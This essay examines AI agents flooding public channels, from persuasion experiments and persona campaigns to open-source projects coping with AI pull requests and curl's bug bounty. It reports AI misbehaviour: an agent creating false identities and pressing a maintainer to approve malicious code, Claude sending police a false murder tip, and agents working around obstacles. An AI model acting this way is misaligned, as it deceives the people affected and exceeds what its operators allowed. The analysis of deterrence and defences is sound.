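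The open conversation changed support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert argument changed it by 1 point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A broader measure of opinion did show a small effect.

The covert chatbot seldom had an opportunity to raise the policy. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added features that encouraged people to talk about the economy. At 10 cents a conversation, a company would pay about $3 for each one that mentioned the policy. Users likely to give the chatbot more opportunities received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those likely to give it the fewest, but their opinions did not change more. Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

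The two experiments are fairly consistent with each other. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people for their attention, and people usually don't give a stranger's message a quarter of an hour. But a chatbot that waits for its user to mention the economy is only a partial guide to an agent on a public forum, which can look for people already arguing about its subject.

### Coordinated personas

Researchers from the University of Zurich tested that situation without telling the people involved. For about four months until early 2025, they posted AI-written comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. In some comments, the accounts posed as invented people, including a trauma counsellor. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments and received over 100 of the marks that users award to someone who changes their mind. In an unpublished draft, the researchers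 reported a success rate several times that of ordinary users. People visit the forum to hear opposing arguments, so the same comments would probably persuade fewer people elsewhere.

Real campaigns have left less evidence of success. In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial operation that had used Claude to run more than 100 political personas on Facebook and X. The model wrote posts and decided when each account should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but none of their posts spread widely, and interactions don't show whether anyone changed their mind. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) assesses later misuse by how much AI adds to an attacker's speed, scale and depth. A company can count only the misuse it notices among its own customers, so people who run open models on their own machines don't appear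 in such reports.

Simulations can show what AI agents are capable of, but they don't measure the effect agents have had on the public. In 2025 a team at the University of Southern California filled a small artificial social network with AI agents and gave some of them a shared campaign to promote. Telling those agents who their teammates were produced almost as much coordination as letting them plan together. The audience was also made of AI agents, so the experiment is weak evidence of how real voters would respond. But the coordinated accounts shared one another's posts and formed dense clusters. A platform could look for that pattern, much as Yahoo's researchers looked for webmail accounts that voted alike.

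An agent can also invent people without being told to. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran cybersecurity tests in which agents had access to the live internet. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model studied the maintainers of an open-source project, created false identities and pressed one maintainer to approve malicious code.

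The reviewer recognised the code as harmful and rejected it, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The institute's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes, says that the agents' attempts failed and that the institute knows of no harm. This case involved one agent over a few days rather than a network of accounts over months, but it still shows that maintainers can't treat several people's support for a change as independent opinions unless they know who those people are. Douceur made the same point about computer networks.

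### An invented murder tip

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had assigned it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was on a police site that asks the public for information. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which Claude claimed to have seen "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

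Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) lists submitting a sensitive form as one of four kinds of unintended action the company had found, and reports that the cases had minimal effects.

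*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and did not forward it to the police. Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, more than ten weeks later, according to *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (Novaknown, 2026). The company told the police on 7 October, and they called the delay unacceptable.

The break-even formula can't explain this tip, because nobody stood to gain from it. Automation still mattered, because an automated test can visit far more pages than a person would by hand, and at that scale even a rare mistake will happen sometimes. If one task in 100,000 ends in a false submission, a company that runs a million tasks a month will send ten a month. Each one looks to its recipient like the work of a lone crank, and only the company can see that they all came from the same source.

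### Who could be deterred?

A penalty could not have deterred the model the way a fine deters a merchant, and no person had decided to lie. Laws against false reports to the police usually apply to people who know that a report is false, and nobody at Anthropic knew that Claude's report was false when Claude sent it. But the people who build agents and those who put them to work can respond to a penalty. They save money and time by taking fewer precautions.

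Suppose a company could prevent the ten false submissions by testing on copies of websites, at a cost of $10,000 a month. If only one of the ten is ever detected, the penalty for it must exceed $10,000 for the precaution to save the company money, but if all ten are detected, just over $1,000 each is enough. Much smaller penalties can therefore be sufficient when detection is more likely.

Detection depends mostly on the company itself. The police had the tip in their records for 81 days and could not have known that an AI wrote it. Stan reports that the White House now requires disclosure of such incidents, which should reveal more of them. But a company that faces a heavy fine for everything it finds in its logs has a reason not to look. Penalties will work better if they are much lower for companies that search their logs and report promptly than for companies that leave victims to find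 out for themselves.

An AI agent's developer can train the model to stop when it meets a restriction. Its deployer chooses the websites, instructions and permissions, and can require a person's approval before the agent submits anything that an official will act on. Anthropic was both developer and deployer in the Philadelphia case, so it was responsible for both kinds of control. It described most of the behaviour in its report as "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle when it can't finish a task, and said it was changing Claude's training. It also switched off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

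In the AI Security Institute's tests, by contrast, most of the duty to contain the agents fell on the institute. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that the institute had disabled some of the developers' safeguards and deliberately given the agents internet access without telling them what they must not do there. A developer can hardly be held responsible for a safeguard that someone else has switched off. The institute says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

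Duties on developers and deployers have little effect when an anonymous person runs an open model at home. The developer can't see what the model does, and the deployer may be as hard to find as any spammer. Rules for companies can reduce accidents and some misuse of the companies' own services, but stopping an anonymous deployer still depends on the older measures.

### When recipients have AI too

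Much of what agents write is useful. An agent that correctly fills in a visa form for someone with poor English saves the applicant and the official time. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasion could help small charities compete with richer ones. An office that refused everything from agents would lose useful submissions, so it has reason to judge each one individually. AI can do some of that judging.

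A hypothetical charity receives 100 honest grant applications a month and spends 15 minutes on each, or 25 hours in all. If agents add 900 worthless ones, reading everything would take 250 hours. The charity instead pays 5 cents per application for an AI screen, or $50 a month, and its staff read whatever passes.

| The screen's performance | Applications staff read | Hours | Honest applications lost |
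|---|---|---|---|
| No screen | 1,000 | 250 | 0 |
| Passes 5% of worthless ones, rejects 2% of honest ones | 143 | 36 | 2 |
| Passes 30% of worthless ones, rejects 2% of honest ones | 368 | 92 | 2 |

The screen's mistakes matter much more here than its price, because each worthless application that passes takes someone a quarter of an hour to read. Cheaper checking offsets cheaper production only if the share of worthless items that get through falls about as fast as their number rises. If agents send 9,000 worthless applications instead of 900, the better screen passes 450 of them, and the charity's staff again have more than 130 hours of reading.

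Senders can also use AI to check their own work. If an applicant can run a similar screen, he can revise a worthless application until it passes, and the 5% will gradually rise. This is harder when the check uses information that he doesn't have or can't change, such as the charity's records of earlier grants or a company register. Such checks also avoid the shared blind spots that Catalini and colleagues warned about.

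How strict a filter can be also depends on the harm done by losing an honest item. A charity may accept losing two applications in a hundred, but a police force can't as easily accept losing a tip that might solve a murder, and the filter that caught Claude's message may also catch genuine ones. Detectives often keep some facts of a case secret so that they can recognise someone who was really there. An agent that has read only the public page can't supply those facts, but neither can an honest witness who saw only a car driving away.

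## What happened when AI agents flooded open-source projects?

The volunteers who run open-source software projects have the same problem as the hypothetical charity, with pull requests instead of grant applications. Anyone may use and change their software, and they have long invited strangers to send improvements. When AI agents made it almost effortless to write those improvements, projects responded with quotas, vouching, disclosure rules and automated checks, and one well-known project stopped paying for reports. They tried most of these measures within about a year.

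### How a pull request works

Many projects keep their code on GitHub, the best-known code-hosting site. A change from an outsider usually goes through these steps:

1. The contributor makes his own copy of the project's code, called a fork, and edits it.
2. He opens a pull request, a page that shows every line he has added or deleted and explains why.
3. Computers build the changed software and run the project's tests on it.
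4. A maintainer, who has permission to change the project's code, reads the request. She has to decide whether the change works, whether it fits the rest of the design, and whether the project wants it at all. She may ask for corrections and read the result.
5. She merges the request, which makes it part of the project, or closes it.

An agent can do the first two steps from a one-sentence prompt, but the fourth still takes someone who knows the project. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) notes that opening a pull request used to take real effort, which showed that the author cared about the project. Maintainers have lost that signal, much as employers lost the signal of a tailored cover letter.

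### How big was the flood?

Developers merged about 25 million pull requests a month across GitHub in January 2023 and more than 90 million by June 2026, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* (2026). These figures count only accepted requests, including those from projects' own members, so they show how much more code people are producing but not how much junk maintainers have to reject.

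Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, counted pull requests that maintainers had called "AI slop", the usual name for low-value AI output. They searched 10,000 popular and mature projects for pull requests with "slop", "ai spam" or a similar term in the title or a label. After removing 173 false matches by hand, they had 1,786 pull requests from 1,074 accounts. The monthly number rose from 13 in September 2025 to a peak of 342 in May 2026 and was still 335 in July, when the data end.

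Only 76 of the 10,000 projects had any such requests. Two of them, the AI library Transformers and the Python tool Click, supplied 42% of the total. These counts are a minimum, because they leave out bad requests that maintainers closed without labelling. The rise is also hard to interpret, because "slop" became a popular word during the same period and maintainers may have started using it for a problem they already had.

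The typical flagged request was small, changing 37 lines in two files. Maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786 flagged requests (0.6%), and half of those they rejected were closed within about six and a half hours. Raskin and colleagues compare this with a study from before AI coding tools, in which projects merged about 85% of pull requests. The comparison is partly circular, because a maintainer who intends to merge a request has little reason to call it slop.

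Raskin and colleagues also read the discussions to see why maintainers had flagged or closed the requests. The table shows the most common reasons, plus failed builds, for the 1,779 requests that were still online. A request could be counted under more than one reason.

| Maintainer's reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| None given | 439 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 |
| Change made no sense to the maintainer | 122 |
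| Looked AI-generated | 117 |
| Change had no value | 92 |
| Broke other contribution rules | 88 |
| Contributor's profile | 82 |
| Duplicated another request | 76 |
| Software failed to build | 42 |

The paper's abstract says that maintainers gave no reason for most requests, but the number without a reason was 439, only about a quarter. Of those, 339 came from Transformers and Click, and in the other projects the share without a reason was about one in ten. A program can easily detect a failed build, and perhaps a duplicate, but recognising that a change has no value takes knowledge of the project. Simple automated checks can therefore remove only part of the work.

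*AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a much higher estimate from a Linux Foundation survey. The 234 maintainers and contributors surveyed judged that about one in four incoming pull requests was low-quality or AI-generated. In projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to a third. These figures are impressions, and they combine low-quality requests with AI-written ones, which may be good. Maintainers of large projects named burnout as their biggest worry about AI-assisted work, while those of smaller ones named code quality.

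### GitHub's limits

In February 2026 GitHub began letting projects turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, people the project has already admitted, according to GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026). In June it added a less drastic option, a limit on how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once. Drafts don't count towards the limit, but an agent's pull requests count towards its user's. Maintainers can exempt people they trust.

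Amazon's quota for self-published books allows a fixed number per day. GitHub's limit depends on how quickly a project deals with each request:

most requests one person can send per day = limit / days each request stays open

Suppose a project lets each person have three pull requests open at once. If requests stay open for two weeks, one person can send about one every five days. If maintainers close them in six and a half hours, that person can send about 11 a day. Rejecting junk quickly therefore lets the sender submit more of it, unless the project also bans them.

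GitHub's limit also has the same weakness as the conference quotas. At least three-quarters of the accounts in Raskin and colleagues' study had sent no more than two flagged requests, so a limit of three would not have stopped them. GitHub concedes that the limit doesn't stop someone from sending requests to hundreds of projects, and is looking for ways to catch people who do.

Early users of the limit were pleased. A maintainer of AutoGPT, an AI agent project, said it had made his team want to review pull requests again. But GitHub chose these testimonials to promote its own feature, and it published no figures on how much review work the limit had saved.

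*Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) reports that GitHub added automatic exemptions on 28 October. A project can now lift the limit for anyone whose account is old enough or who has already had enough requests merged there. This saves maintainers from keeping a list by hand, but account age is a weak sign of commitment. In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, Neil (2026) describes a contributor whose account was more than seven years old but had been almost inactive since late 2018, and who then sent his project three AI-made corrections to spelling and grammar.

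All three corrections were right, but Neil closed them without comment because he suspected that the contributor only wanted a better-looking profile to show employers. Someone with that motive can waste a maintainer's time without breaking anything or deceiving anyone.

### Vouching and closed projects

The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto wrote Vouch, a tool that lets people contribute only after a trusted maintainer has vouched for them. Strangers can't vouch for one another, so it avoids the weakness Douceur found in systems where newcomers can bring in more newcomers. But maintainers still have to spend time getting to know each candidate. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* calls Vouch experimental and gives no results. Hashimoto's own project, the terminal program Ghostty, moved towards accepting contributions by invitation. It also permanently bans people who submit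 bad AI-written code, according to RedMonk, a software analyst firm.

Other projects have stopped taking code from outsiders altogether. The drawing tool tldraw automatically closes their pull requests. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) reports that Flue, a framework for building AI agents, also closes them but turns each one into a bug report or a discussion. Flue's maintainers then have their own agents write the code. This makes sense if code now takes little effort to produce, because the valuable part of an outsider's pull request may be learning that something is broken.

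A project that refuses all outside code keeps out bad contributions, but it also loses good ones. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains the terminal library SwiftTerm, estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (de Icaza, 2026), he says that AI-written fixes used to be wrong or superficial but are now roughly right. Users who could once only report a bug can now send him a usable fix.

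### The end of curl's bug bounty

curl is a program for transferring data that runs in billions of devices. Its maintainers began paying for reports of security flaws in April 2019, and by the end the programme had confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and paid more than $100,000, according to Chiang. Rewards ranged from $500 to $10,000. If an agent can produce a report for 10 cents, sending it pays even when only one report in 5,000 earns the smallest reward.

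More than 15% of the vulnerability reports sent to curl used to be real, but from 2025 the share was below 5%. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation said in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that each report takes two to eight hours of a maintainer's time. At that rate, a project with curl's percentages would once have spent roughly 13 to 53 hours per real vulnerability, and from 2025 at least 40 to 160.

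Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, first tried banning people who sent AI-made reports, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little, he said in a talk described in Brockmeier's *Open source security in spite of AI* (2026). He then ended curl's bug bounty on 31 January 2026, a step he described in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) as an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". Four days after ending it, he wrote that the early data suggested the change might not make much difference.

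By April the bad reports had nearly disappeared. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem and that 15% to 16% of reports now described real vulnerabilities. But reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. The table uses his figures and those for earlier years to estimate how the work changed.

| Period | Reports, relative to 100 in 2025 | Share confirmed | Real vulnerabilities | Other reports |
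|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | under 50 | over 15% | about 7 | about 42 |
| 2025 | 100 | under 5% | under 5 | over 95 |
| Spring 2026 | about 200 | 15–16% | about 31 | about 169 |

Some of those 169 described ordinary bugs worth fixing. Even so, curl's small security team had more reports to read than when the slop was at its worst, and about six times as many vulnerabilities to fix. By May the team was receiving more than one report a day, and Stenberg was working longer hours than ever.

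Ending the bounty probably wasn't the main reason reports improved. Maintainers of 27 other projects told Stenberg that they were seeing the same trend, and AI tools were getting better at finding flaws. curl also moved its reporting to GitHub and then, in March, back to HackerOne, which handles reports for many projects. Money wasn't the only motive for sending reports, either. An audience member at Stenberg's talk said that reports to his project had increased by 600% although it had never paid for any.

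### Asking contributors to disclose AI use

Stenberg had also added a question to curl's report form asking whether the reporter had used AI. The question worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting that they had used it. In Raskin and colleagues' sample, 13.9% of contributors disclosed their use of AI at the start, and another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked.

The Linux Foundation's respondents described themselves as more honest, and only about one in five contributors said they never mention AI. Both figures may be accurate for the people they cover. Raskin and colleagues looked only at requests that a maintainer had flagged, and people who answer a survey about open source probably care more about its customs than people who send requests in bulk.

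Contributors are least likely to disclose that they used AI where disclosure would hurt them most. Chiang cites a website that tracks the AI policies of 221 large or important projects, of which 24 ban AI-generated contributions. Those 24 reject a pull request if the contributor admits using AI to generate it, but may accept it if the contributor lies. The Linux kernel project instead asks contributors to add a line naming the AI tool that assisted them, and doesn't reject their work for it. Some tools also record their own use. Neil could see that Claude had made the spelling corrections because the contributor's changes listed it as a co-author.

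### Reviewing with the project's own agents

Projects were using automated checks long before AI. According to Chiang, no human spends time on a pull request to curl until it has passed all 200 automatic test jobs, and Stenberg has had no trouble with AI-written pull requests. Such tests can show that a change doesn't break what they cover, but not that anyone needs the change.

AI can take on more of the review. Three in four maintainers in the Linux Foundation survey use it to help vet contributions, usually by summarising a change or looking for logical errors. Fewer let it work on its own, with roughly 10% of respondents to a survey by the CNCF (2026), a foundation that supports cloud software, having built AI into their project's automation for reviewing requests and sorting reports.

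The most ambitious example in MacManus's article is the AI SDK, a toolkit from the software company Vercel. By late June 2026 it had more than 1,000 open issues (bug reports and other requests) and almost 800 open pull requests. Vercel set up agents that reproduce a reported bug, write a fix and review it before a person decides whether to merge it. Four weeks later, by Vercel's own figures, these agents were writing 25% to 35% of merged pull requests and closing 70% to 80% of issues, though closing an issue doesn't always solve the user's problem.

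Vercel's engineers trust their own agents more than a stranger's because they know the agents' instructions and have seen how well each setup handles a given kind of bug. Each setup in effect has a reputation, and nobody outside the company can impersonate it. Astro, a tool for building websites, also has users confirm that a suggested fix works before a maintainer looks at it, a check that uses information the agent doesn't have.

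Whether faster reviewing can keep up with faster writing depends on how many more changes arrive. Respondents to the Linux Foundation survey said that AI roughly halves the time they spend writing code and cuts reviewing time by more than 40%. If existing contributors wrote twice as much, and each change took 60% as long to review, maintainers would have 20% more reviewing work (2 × 0.6 = 1.2), which might be manageable. If three times as many changes arrived, they would have 80% more. The savings also shrink on complex tasks, where a mistake is likely to matter most.

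Lamb warns that some maintainers now seem to approve changes only because an agent has approved them. He often sees AI-written code that works but solves the wrong problem, and an AI reviewer that checks only the code may well miss that.

### Apache DataFusion

Lamb helps maintain Apache DataFusion, a query engine that other software uses to search and combine data. The project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer of 2026 and 500 by mid-October. The number of people sending their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours, and some accounts had sent more than 500 across GitHub.

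The maintainers made four main changes:

- They limited each outsider to three open pull requests, not counting drafts.
- They asked agents not to open requests without meaningful human oversight, and closed those that did more quickly.
- They used a program to identify people who sent many requests. If such a person ignored a reviewer's questions or pasted in an agent's answers, they closed the request.
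- They moved the automatic tests to contributors' own copies of the code, so that each test used the contributor's computing allowance on GitHub instead of the project's.

The last change had the clearest result. On some days, tests had waited more than seven hours to start because so many requests were sharing the same computers. After the change, running them took minutes. Nobody had to judge which requests were good, because people who sent more requests used more of their own allowance. An honest contributor with one request would hardly notice the limit.

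The work of reading code is harder to shift to the contributor. Lamb now asks for changes much more often and makes contributors explain their work in their own words. One change shrank from more than 1,200 lines to 191 before he was satisfied. The shorter version will be easier for the next person to read, but Lamb had to go through several versions first.

The number of open requests was still climbing on 1 December, though it might have climbed faster without the limit. But it would take only 167 people with three requests each to fill a queue of 500.

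Whose requests get reviewed first may also matter more than the length of the queue. Lamb used to give newcomers priority, partly because the project needed more programmers. In an earlier post, *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (Lamb, 2026), he wrote that new requests often kept him from answering established contributors for weeks. He now prefers requests from people who use the software, have contributed before, have another contributor's approval or have an established GitHub account. If he keeps to that, useful work can move faster even while the backlog grows.

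### What honest newcomers lose

Under Lamb's plan, a student with a new account and a good first change will wait longer because of other people's submissions. Friedman and Resnick's theory of cheap pseudonyms predicts this disadvantage for newcomers. Lamb acknowledges that newcomers need a record to get attention and can't build one without it, but he is confident that motivated people will find a way. Some will, but maintainers are unlikely to hear from those who give up.

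Occasional contributors already seem to be having more trouble getting their work accepted. Raskin and colleagues cite an analysis of 294 projects in which the share of pull requests merged fell more for one-time contributors than for others. How much of the larger drop was unfair is unclear, because those contributors may also have been sending worse work.

The Godot game engine project has tried to stay open to newcomers. *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (Godot Foundation, 2026) requires anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests to get permission before adding a feature or making a major revision, but they can still fix bugs and improve the documentation. Godot bans contributions by autonomous agents and substantial AI-written code, mainly because its reviewers want to spend their time teaching people who may become maintainers. Contributors who merely pass feedback to a chatbot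 don't learn from it. A project that turns newcomers away to save its reviewers' time could have fewer reviewers in a few years.

Restrictions can also shut out people who don't write code. Since 29 June, GitHub has let projects accept issues only from collaborators. Chiang objects that issues are the main way for ordinary users to report problems. A project with this setting may not learn of a fault until a collaborator runs into it.

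Chiang would like outsiders to help with reviewing, and projects to count reviews as contributions. This would add to projects' scarce reviewing capacity and give newcomers another way to earn trust. But an agent can also write a plausible review, so maintainers would have to check whether the reviewers had understood the code.

### When the trusted account is the problem

Chiang mainly objects that these restrictions reduce the number of bad contributions without making projects much more secure. In 2024 somebody hid a backdoor in the compression tool xz after spending about two years gaining the maintainer's trust. In 2025 the Shai-Hulud worm stole developers' credentials and used them to publish infected versions of their software. In both cases, the malicious releases came from accounts that projects already trusted, so neither a limit on newcomers nor a vouching system would have stopped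 them.

Most projects adopted limits to save their maintainers' time, so the limits should not be judged a failure for not preventing such attacks. But agents can build up a good record with little effort, so exemptions based on past work may create a new weakness. Under Godot's rule, an account with four merged typo corrections no longer counts as a newcomer. Three spelling corrections like the ones Neil rejected would, if merged, leave an account one short of that number.

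A trusted account's permissions therefore matter more than how it earned the trust. Someone on GitHub's exemption list can open more pull requests, but a maintainer still has to read and merge them. The xz attacker had become a maintainer and could publish releases without anyone else's approval.
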